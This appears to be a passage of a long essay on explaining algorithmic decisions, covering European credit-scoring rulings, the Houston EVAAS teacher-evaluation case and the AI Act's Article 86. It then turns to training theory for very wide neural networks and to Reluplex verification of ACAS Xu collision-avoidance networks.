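Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies, warning that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation has to deal with the individual case. It said it would apply the ruling immediately and that companies that failed to comply could face fines. In September 2025 it acted against another agency, KSV1870, after a consumer complained. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores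 about him for use in automated decisions unless he consents.

The courts have been more restrictive about who can claim an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, ruled on 11 June 2026 in the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had decided in his favour, finding it sufficient that the retailer could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their score was too low. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. In line with its rulings since December 2025, it held that the right to an explanation applies only if a score played a decisive part in a specific automated decision that significantly affected the person, and the lower court had not established that there was such a decision.

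CK could point to a contract she didn't get. An online shopper who never sees the option to pay by invoice is in a harder position, because he may not know that anyone made a decision about him. He would need an explanation to find out, but he has to justify asking for it.

### The Houston teachers

American teachers had already won a partial victory over a secret formula, but on different grounds. From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers by "value added", an estimate of how much each had improved students' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with its EVAAS system. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low score, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of those it rated ineffective.

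The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlines the calculation. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. For example, if a class fell 4 points short and the standard error was 2, the teacher got −2.00 and avoided the lowest category. With a standard error of 1.9, she would get −2.11 and fall into it. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two scores led to different ratings.

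SAS kept its equations and code secret from the teachers and from the district, which did not check the scores. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores with the information they had. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

To check her score, a teacher would have needed the other teachers' data as well as the complete formula. The district told teachers that it could not correct just one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. For example, suppose three classes improve by 4, 6 and 8 points, and each teacher's score is the difference from the average of the three. The scores are −2, 0 and +2. If the first class actually improved by 7 points, the average rises from 6 to 7 and the scores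 become 0, −1 and +1. The second teacher is now below average although nothing about her class has changed. CK's expert had asked for other people's data for a different purpose, to test whether the formula was genuine.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take people's property without due process. For many of the teachers, that property included their jobs. Magistrate judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for drug use. A laboratory had found traces of cocaine in their urine, but the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for the samples. In May 2017 Smith similarly held that general information about EVAAS could not replace the means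 to verify a score, and he allowed the due-process claim to proceed.

The judge did not tell SAS to publish anything. If a public body makes important decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". SAS could keep its formula secret, but the district might have to stop using it to dismiss people.

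Smith dismissed the other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was not a rational way to identify effective teachers. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores correlated with effectiveness as measured by test results. A teacher could therefore object that she had no way to check the arithmetic, but not that it measured her teaching poorly.

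The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers can't independently test or challenge, according to a union press release reposted by Ravitch (2017) in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 of the union's legal costs. The district had stopped calculating the scores before the ruling, but had not ruled out using them again.

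The Houston teachers needed to be able to recalculate a score, whereas the Court of Justice required an explanation that CK could understand. An explanation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. SAS's code and the test results of every student in Texas might have let an expert verify a teacher's rating, but they would not have been an intelligible explanation under the GDPR. Conversely, a teacher might learn that her rating would have been one category higher if her class had improved by two more points. She would understand this but still couldn't tell whether SAS had used the right students' results. The Houston standard also binds only public bodies, because the Fourteenth Amendment does not apply to a private phone company.

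### Whether experts could translate the formula

Langenbucher and Bauer, professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, doubt that the Court of Justice helped consumers. They accept that few people could follow a complex formula, but point out that people could take it to an expert. Experts have mathematical methods for condensing a complicated model into a form that they, or even ordinary consumers, can understand. They could also audit the model and help people prepare lawsuits. Experts can do none of this if nobody outside the company gets the formula.

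Langenbucher and Bauer also worry about who writes the explanations. The invented applicant with 15 points could have reached 30 in three ways. Without the unpaid bill she would have had 35 points, and with three more years at her address or a home in another district she would have had 30. All three explanations are true, but an agency that can choose will probably mention the bill, which sounds like her own fault, and leave out the district, which a lawyer might attack as unfair. She would not notice the omission unless she or someone else could examine the model. Langenbucher and Bauer suggest that a neutral body, perhaps a regulator, should inspect models and write standardised explanations.

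The objection about experts assumes that the ruling denies customers access to the formula. That reading is plausible, since the Court cited official guidelines under which companies don't necessarily have to disclose details of the algorithm. But the Court held only that a formula is not sufficient, which leaves open whether a customer may also have it. It also allowed the authority or court that inspects the secret material to pass on all or part of it, so CK's expert could still get the formula that way. The objection is stronger in everyday cases, because most people refused a phone contract won't go to court to get a formula for an expert to read.

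The worry about selective explanations is harder to answer, and trade secrets add to the difficulty. Langenbucher and Bauer argue that explaining individual results typically doesn't allow anyone to reconstruct the whole model. This is reasonable for a complicated model but not for a simple sum. If the applicant learns that her score would have been 35 without the bill, 20 with one more year at her address and 30 in another district, she can deduce that a bill costs 20 points, a year earns 5 and the district costs 15. Since she has 15 points, the starting value must be 40, which gives her the entire formula. An agency with a simple score can keep its formula secret only by giving fewer examples, which makes it easier to leave out the embarrassing ones.

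### Whether affected people need the mechanism

Some critics doubt that such explanations are worth requiring. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue that post-hoc explanations often fail to reveal the actual reasons for a decision, help people plan what to do next, or support a judgement that someone is to blame. Where understanding matters, they would rather use a model that people can interpret directly, even if it may be less accurate.

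The Court's suggested explanation avoids part of this criticism. If an agency removes the unpaid bill from the applicant's file and reruns its real model, the new score is that model's actual output, not an approximation. But the explanation may still be poor advice, because it assumes that nothing else in her file changes and that the agency keeps the same model. It also doesn't show why an unpaid bill should lower the score by 20 points.

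Publishing a formula can leave a complaint unanswered, as it did for the person in Hesse who asked what a flat had to do with their finances. Similarly, a Houston teacher who had confirmed her score of −2.01 exactly would still have wanted to know why progress on a test should decide whether she was a good teacher.

Still, customers who can't see how a score was calculated may not be able to tell what to complain about. D&B maintained that CK's rating was excellent, but the phone company refused her because it was poor. D&B might have sent the company a different score from the one it described to her, or the company might have misread a good one. To find out what happened, someone on CK's side or in a court needed to see the calculation, though CK did not need to understand the formula herself. This is a reason to require a calculation that investigators can check as well as a plain explanation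 for the customer.

### The rules at the end of 2026

CK's right under the GDPR applies throughout the EU. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. The right can therefore apply to a credit agency even if another company makes the final decision.

Germany also regulates scoring specifically in section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, in force since November 2026. The government's 2024 draft of the section would have let people ask which data and criteria went into their score and how heavily the most influential ones counted. Such weights are closer to what CK's expert wanted than to the Court's example, an explanation of how different data would have changed the result.

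Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and evaluating employees. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, which need not include a formula. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a customer like CK would ask the phone company, not the agency that built the score. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, which limits what it adds for people the GDPR covers.

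Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing, until December 2027 at the latest, the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but the article is hard to apply without those rules because they determine which systems it covers.

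## Very wide neural networks: when training can be solved mathematically

Courts and regulators ask for explanations of finished models, whereas Lipton asked about training. He wrote that deep networks lacked a training guarantee, and two years later researchers proved guarantees for networks with enough units in each layer. The proofs give formulas for how such a network's errors shrink during training and for each prediction the trained network makes. However, the training they describe differs in an important way from that of most practical networks.

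### Why no guarantee covers every network

The proof for linear regression depended on a convex loss surface. Two hidden units are enough to lose that. Consider the network

output = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x),

where ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose there are two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, and the right output for both is 1. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 fit perfectly. Swapping the two units gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, which fit just as well. Halfway between these solutions both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for both examples and the squared error is 2. On a convex surface, the point halfway between two perfect solutions would also be perfect.

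The same swap works in any layer. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, all with the same loss.

Some non-convex surfaces are easy to descend, so non-convexity alone doesn't rule out a guarantee that training will succeed. But computational hardness results show that no efficient method can work for every network and dataset unless all NP-complete problems have efficient solutions. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let a network of three units reproduce a given set of examples. Each unit in their network outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold.

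Training is also hard with ReLU units. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even for a single unit, and that getting close to the minimum is hard too. That proof requires the number of inputs to grow, but *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) cites a proof that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even with only two inputs. ∃ℝ-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. One example is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

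As with decision trees, these proofs concern only the worst case. In Blum and Rivest's proof, the network has only three units, but there can be any number of examples, however hard they are to fit. A network with far more units than examples has many more ways to fit them, and the 2018 guarantees apply to such networks.

### From weights to outputs

Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ · x),

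where x is now a list of inputs, each wᵣ is a list of weights drawn at random, and each aᵣ is randomly 1 or −1. Training changes only the wᵣ. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, analysed this network by following its outputs on the training examples and paying little attention to individual weights.

The first step is to linearise the network around its starting weights, which replaces it with a straight-line approximation:

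f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · (change in weights).

f₀ is the untrained network, and g(x) lists how much the output for x changes per unit of change in each weight. The approximation is a linear regression whose inputs are the numbers in g(x). It can still be a complicated function of x, but the weights enter it linearly, so its squared error is convex.

Next, suppose training takes infinitely small steps downhill on half the squared error. Each example i has a target yᵢ and a current output fᵢ, and it pushes the weights in the direction g(xᵢ) with a force equal to its error, yᵢ − fᵢ. That push also moves the outputs for the other examples. Adding up all the pushes gives

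rate of change of fᵢ = Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)(yⱼ − fⱼ), where K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ).

K is the neural tangent kernel. Like the kernel in a support vector machine, it measures how similar two cases are, in the sense of how much training on one changes the output for the other. For the network above it works out as

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × the share of hidden units that are active on both inputs,

where a unit is active if its weighted sum is positive.

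In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights do, and the equation is hard to solve. The equation becomes easy to solve in a very wide network. At the start of training, the share of active units is an average over m random units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed number as m grows. Training then hardly changes this share, because each unit needs to change only slightly. With 10,000 units, changing the output by 1 takes a change of only about 0.01 in each unit's weighted sum, because the small contributions add up. The sums start out with a typical size of 1, so fewer than 1% of them are close enough to zero for such a change to switch the unit on or off.

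Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that, as the layers of a network of any depth become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a limit and stays there throughout training. The limit depends only on the depth, the function between layers and the spread of the starting weights. Their proof assumes that the function between layers is smooth, which ReLU is not.

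### Two late deliveries

Suppose the courier from the first example uses a very wide network to predict how many minutes late a delivery will be. The courier describes each delivery by a list of numbers and rescales the list to length 1, so the angle between two lists measures how different the deliveries are. It has data on two past deliveries, whose lists are 60° apart. The first was 3 minutes late and the second was 1 minute late.

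For lists of length 1 at an angle φ, the product xᵢ · xⱼ is cos φ, and the share of random units active on both is (180° − φ)/360°. Each delivery compared with itself gives K = 1 × ½ = ½. The two compared with each other give ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. If the untrained network outputs 0 for both, the equations are

rate of change of f₁ = ½(3 − f₁) + ⅙(1 − f₂)
rate of change of f₂ = ⅙(3 − f₁) + ½(1 − f₂).

Adding the two lines shows that the sum of the errors shrinks at a rate of ½ + ⅙ = ⅔, and subtracting them shows that their difference shrinks at a rate of ½ − ⅙ = ⅓. These rates are the eigenvalues of the kernel. The errors start at 3 and 1, so after time t their sum is 4e^(−2t/3) and their difference is 2e^(−t/3). The sum and difference together determine both outputs at every moment.

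| Time | Output for the first delivery (target 3) | Output for the second delivery (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 2.83 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 2.98 | 1.02 |

The second output overshoots its target because fitting the first delivery also raises it. It then falls back toward the target. Anyone could have calculated the values in this table before training began.

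With more examples there are more eigenvalues, and they can differ greatly. Jacot and colleagues estimated them for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network with layers 10,000 units wide. The largest was 0.0457, for a pattern that is nearly the same for every image, and the next was 0.00108. Such a network therefore corrects the overall level of its outputs about 42 times as fast as it learns the first distinction between digits. Patterns with small eigenvalues are learned slowly and are often noise, which gives a mathematical reason for the common practice of stopping training early.

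### How wide the network has to be

Du and colleagues proved that a large enough finite width is sufficient if no two training inputs are parallel. This condition plays the same role as the nonzero determinant in linear regression, and it ensures that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is greater than zero. With high probability, the total squared error at time t is then at most e^(−λ₀t) times its initial value.

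The proof shows that two conditions maintain each other. While the weights stay near their starting values, the smallest eigenvalue can't fall below half of λ₀, so the errors shrink exponentially. This limits the total change in the weights, which keeps them near their starting values. In the courier's case, λ₀ is ⅓ and the squared error starts at 10, so the bound at time 3 is 3.7. The actual error in the table is about 0.4.

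The loop closes only if the network is wide enough. With n examples and a chance δ that the random start is an unlucky one, the required number of hidden units is of the order

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³).

For the courier's two deliveries and a 1% chance of failure, that is about five billion units, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The same calculation for a thousand deliveries gives at least 10²⁵, because λ₀ can't exceed ½. Du and colleagues used simple tools to keep the proof clean, and expected better ones to reduce the number of units required.

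The width actually needed is surely much lower. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks with 50 units per layer on four data points, the results were already close to the infinite-width prediction.

In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) extended the guarantee to deep ReLU networks, including the convolutional and residual types used for images, and to training on random batches of examples. They proved that near a random start the surface is almost convex and is steep wherever the error is large, so training can't get stuck at a bad point. The width they need is a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and how close together the two most similar examples are. They don't work out the exponents, and they concede that their polynomials are "quite large" and might not apply directly in practice.

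These theorems guarantee that the network will fit its training data, but not that its predictions will be correct on other data. Du and colleagues mention experiments in which other researchers replaced the true labels with random ones and the networks still reached zero training error. The proof would also hold if the courier's records were scrambled.

### A prediction as a sum over past cases

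The same mathematics gives a formula for the trained network's output on a new case. If the untrained network outputs zero everywhere, then

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) yᵢ.

Every prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The weights cᵢ(x) come from solving a set of linear equations built from the kernel, and they depend on the inputs but not on the outcomes.

Suppose a new delivery lies halfway between the two old ones, 30° from each. The weights come out at 0.54 each, and the predicted delay is

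0.54 × 3 + 0.54 × 1 ≈ 2.2 minutes.

Another new delivery lies 30° from the first but on the other side, so it is 90° from the second and has a kernel value of zero with it. Its prediction is

0.81 × 3 − 0.27 × 1 ≈ 2.2 minutes.

The two customers get the same estimate for different reasons, and the formula shows both. It is the network's actual calculation rather than a post-hoc guess, up to an error that vanishes as the width grows.

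It would still be hard to use. The second customer would learn that one past delivery counts against her estimate although her own has nothing in common with it. The mathematical reason is that if the second delivery had been later, the network would have attributed more of the first delay to what the two old deliveries share and the new one lacks. Few customers would work that out from the number −0.27. A firm with a million records would have a million such terms, and as with a curved support vector machine, publishing them would mean publishing other customers' data.

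The result also depends on chance. If the untrained network doesn't output zero, Jacot and colleagues' formula has a second term, which carries part of that random starting output into the final prediction. The term disappears on the training examples but not elsewhere. If the courier's untrained network happened to output 1 for the first new delivery and 0 for both old ones, the trained network would predict 3.2 minutes instead of 2.2. Unlike swapping hidden units, which changes the solution but not the predictions, a different random start can change the estimate a customer gets. Engineers can avoid this by making the starting outputs very small.

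### What a fixed kernel leaves out

The courier's kernel depended only on the angles between deliveries, so it would have been the same if the firm had wanted to predict fuel use or the chance of a complaint. In this theory, the network's architecture determines which cases count as similar before training starts, and the outcomes don't affect that similarity.

Practical networks do better than these solvable ones. Their hidden units change during training to pick out whatever matters for the task, which researchers call feature learning. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls training without feature learning "lazy" and shows that almost any model, wide or not, can train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data.

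An experiment from that work, reproduced in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), shows the difference in a network of ordinary size. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the output multiplier is 30, the loss falls but the weights barely move. When it is 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the directions of the three units they are imitating. Someone who inspected the weights could discover how the data was produced in the second case, but in the first the weights would still look random.

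A network that can't adapt its features often needs more examples, so the fixed-kernel theory tends to overestimate how much data real networks need. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), practical networks probably leave the lazy regime because they have finite width and train with larger steps than the theory allows. The theory may fit some later stages of training better. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model to a new task.

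An infinitely wide network can learn features. The courier's network divides its output by the square root of the width. If the output is divided by the width itself, the weights have to move much further to fit the data. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deep networks with similar scaling learn features while keeping them linearly independent across the training examples, so no example's features are a weighted sum of the others'.

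The slope of the loss with respect to the last layer is the sum of each training example's features multiplied by its error. If the examples' features are independent, this sum is zero only when every error is zero, so training can converge only to a perfect fit. This is the kind of guarantee Lipton wanted for networks that learn features, but it holds only at infinite width.

The same theory lets engineers tune the step size on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one, although Simon and colleagues note that the mathematics doesn't fully explain how well this works.

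### Deep linear networks

Researchers can also solve feature learning exactly in some networks of ordinary width if they leave out the non-linear functions between layers. This gives a deep linear network, which can represent only linear relationships but has a non-convex loss. The smallest example is the courier's two-parameter model, which multiplies the distance by u × v and has a loss of 10(uv − 4)² + 10.

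If training takes infinitely small steps, u² − v² never changes, because u² and v² change by the same amount. Simon and colleagues describe the general version of this rule, which holds between neighbouring layers of any deep linear network. The rule lets us work out where training ends from where it starts. A start at u = 4 and v = −1 has u² − v² = 15, so training takes it to u = 4 and v = 1 rather than to u = v = 2. A start at u = 1 and v = −1 has u² − v² = 0 and gets stuck at u = v = 0. This happens only when u = −v at the start, so a random start almost never leads there.

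We can also solve for the speed. If u and v start out equal, the product p = uv follows

p = 4 / (1 + (4/p₀ − 1)e^(−t)),

where p₀ is its starting value and t is time in suitable units. Suppose u and v both start at 0.02, so that p₀ = 0.0004. At t = 5 the product is still only 0.06 and the loss has fallen from 170 to 165. At t = 9.2 the product is 2, and by t = 14 it is 3.97 and the loss is almost at its minimum. An engineer who gave up at t = 5 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn.

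*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) found the same long plateaus and sudden drops in larger deep linear networks. These networks learn each independent pattern in the data along its own curve, starting with the strongest. Non-linear networks often behave similarly. But the exact solutions require specially prepared data and starting weights. Simon and colleagues report that no general framework yet covers networks that are non-linear in both their inputs and their weights.

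### Training at the edge of stability

The theories so far mostly assume tiny steps, but real training uses larger ones. For linear regression, the step size must stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, or the search diverges. That curvature is the same everywhere in linear regression, but in a network it depends on the weights. Researchers call the largest curvature at a given point the sharpness.

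*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the sharpness rises during training until it reaches the limit, 2 divided by the step size, and then hovers there. One would expect successful training to keep the sharpness below this limit. The weights swing back and forth and the loss goes up and down from step to step, but over longer periods the loss keeps falling.

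The two-parameter courier shows how this is possible. At any solution the sharpness is 20(u² + v²), which is 160 at u = v = 2 and 340 at u = 4 and v = 1. With a step size of 0.01 the limit is 200, so gradient descent can't settle at the second solution. If it starts very close to that solution, at u = 4 and v = 1.01, uv − 4 takes the values 0.04, −0.10, 0.23, −0.55, 1.30, −3.08 and 5.81. This difference then shrinks again, and gradient descent settles at about u = −2.09 and v = −1.91, where the sharpness is 161. On a simple bowl the difference would grow forever.

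This happens because u² − v² stays constant only for infinitely small steps. Each real step multiplies it by 1 − c², where c is 0.2 times the gap between uv and 4. Larger swings therefore bring u and v closer to balance, unless c² exceeds 2. Balanced solutions are flatter, so the swings reduce the sharpness that caused them.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, built on earlier work that had found this feedback in networks generally. Suppose the weights swing around an average position by a distance x, along the direction d in which the surface curves most. The slope at the displaced point is approximately

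∇L + xS d + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L is the slope of the loss at the average position, S is the sharpness there and ∇S is the slope of the sharpness. Over many swings x averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. But x² is never negative, so the last term remains. The average position therefore moves as if training were reducing both the loss and the sharpness:

rate of change of the average position = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

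η is the step size and σ² is the average of x². To find σ², Cohen and colleagues used the observation that the sharpness stays at its limit. Only one value makes the downward push from the swings exactly cancel the sharpness's tendency to rise:

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|².

They call the resulting smooth path the central flow. In one test, they trained a small image network with a step size of 0.01, so the limit was again 200. The sharpness reached that limit after about 2,900 steps. From then on, the predictions of the infinitely-small-steps theory drifted away from the real weights, while the central flow stayed close to them and correctly predicted the size of the swings. The loss falls steadily along the central flow, so the ups and downs that engineers see come from the swings around it.

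The derivation of the central flow was informal, so experiments had to justify it. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since proved that gradient descent approaches the central flow if the loss surface forms a sharp valley. The original derivation also covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas practical training usually uses random batches.

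Two rival models track the swings themselves. *Rod Flow* (2026) follows gradient descent closely on a simple two-parameter loss where the central flow takes a different path. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces how the sharpness overshoots its limit and then settles, which the central flow leaves out. On an image network, both Edge Flow and the central flow matched the real loss, but their weights stayed closer to each other than to the real weights.

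Training at the edge also changes the kernel. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) compares the central flow with training in infinitely small steps from the same points, and finds that the central flow aligns the kernel better with the training targets. The swings that the fixed-kernel theory rules out therefore seem to help a network learn which cases belong together.

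### How far Lipton's statement still holds

Lipton's remark that nobody understands how deep networks' training methods work is now too strong. Researchers can explain why training survives steps that should make it diverge, and in some settings they can predict its path numerically. But Simon and colleagues call the current understanding "primitive". Nobody can explain quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises, and nobody knows why Adam and other adaptive training methods beat plain gradient descent on large language models. The challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", as Simon and colleagues put it, since engineers can record every weight at every step.

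Lipton is still right that, for the networks people use, nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. The proofs that cover finite networks require impractically large widths and a kernel that barely changes, and the proof that allows features to change requires infinite width. Researchers have to compute the central flow step by step on the actual network and data, so it describes the path training takes but doesn't prove beforehand that training will reach a good solution.

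A model's loss on new data falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase, so developers forecast a large model's loss by training small models and extrapolating. But they have to measure the curve, because no theory can yet derive its steepness for realistic cases. The forecast also covers only the average loss, so a customer can't use it to find out whether retraining will change her own estimate.

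Simon and colleagues write that the most promising research favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds", as physics often does, so theorists may not be aiming for a guarantee. An insurer that retrains its model every month could use such a theory to predict how the model will usually turn out. To rule out a bad one, it would still have to test each new model before using it.

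## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proving what it does across a range of inputs

If a wrong output could cause a mid-air collision, engineers would rather have a proof that covers every input in a range than a set of test results. Researchers have produced such proofs for trained neural networks, which counts against Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' view that deep networks cannot be analyzed mathematically.

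The standard example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers first stored the best advice for each situation in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to imitate it, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the direction to the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system picks one of the 45 networks based on its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are at the same altitude. That network scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5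 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

The network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Anyone with the weights can rerun the calculation but would learn little from reading it. Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this left the cases in between untested.

### A property written as inequalities

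Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have and built a program to check them. The third is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In feet, radians and feet per second, "straight ahead and flying towards the drone" means

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
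drone's speed ≥ 980
intruder's speed ≥ 960.

The program searches for a violation, which is an input that satisfies all these conditions and for which

score of "clear of conflict" ≤ score of every other advisory.

If it finds one, the property is false. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

### Searching the cases

A ReLU is on when it passes a positive number along and off when it turns a negative one into zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, only additions and multiplications by constants remain, so the network is a linear formula. The whole network is made up of such formulas, each valid in its own region of the inputs. Looking for a violation within one region means finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. This is a linear programming problem, which computers are very good at solving.

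Suppose a toy network has one input x, which is how far the intruder is to the right of the drone, in thousands of feet. Negative values mean it is to the left. The network gives turning a fixed score of 1 and gives "clear of conflict" the score

3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

We call the two units R and L, for right and left. We want to prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" for x between −1 and 1.5. A violation would need a score of 1 or less.

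| R | L | Inputs | Score | Violation requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1.5 | 3 − x | x ≥ 2 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | 3 + x | x ≤ −2 |
| Both on or both off | | Only 0 | 3 | Impossible |

No case allows a violation, so the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the range went up to 2.5, the search would find a counterexample, such as x = 2.2, where the score is 0.8.

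An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, so nobody can check them one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them by postponing the choice:

1. It treats the number going into each ReLU and the number coming out as unrelated, which leaves an ordinary linear programming problem. In the toy network, a "violation" is then easy to find: x = 0, with R putting out 2 and L putting out 0.
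2. It checks the ReLUs. R receives 0, so it can't put out 2. The program changes one of the two numbers to repair this, then repairs whatever the change has broken elsewhere.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, the program splits the problem into one case with that ReLU on and another with it off.
4. Along the way, it works out tighter limits on each number. If R is on, x can't be negative, so L contributes nothing and the score is at least 1.5. If R is off, L puts out at most 1 and the score is at least 2. One split is enough to prove the property.

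In the real networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. To prove the third property for 42 networks, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network.

### What the worst case rules out

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed input.

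To show that the problem is as hard as any other NP-complete one, they turned logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 when this clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network can add up one such expression per clause. With n clauses, the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for every network would also solve every puzzle.

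The proof must also exclude inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The condition printed in the paper does not, because 0.5 satisfies it. The theorem still holds, since other conditions do exclude these inputs. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

As with training, this is a worst-case result. Every verification program will probably be impractically slow on some networks, but even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable. In the 2026 round of an annual contest for these programs, four programs solved every problem in a set of 100 such networks, with up to 100 true-or-false variables (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

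### The ten properties in 2017 and 2026

The contest also includes the ACAS Xu properties. The last column of the table gives the contest's verdicts for the networks that Katz and colleagues tested. This assumes that the published results follow the original numbering, as their pattern suggests.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex, 2017 | Time | Contest, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours | All proved |
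| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours | 2 proved, 34 violated |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours | All proved |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours | All proved |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours | Proved |
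| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | | Violated |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours | Violated |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours | Proved |
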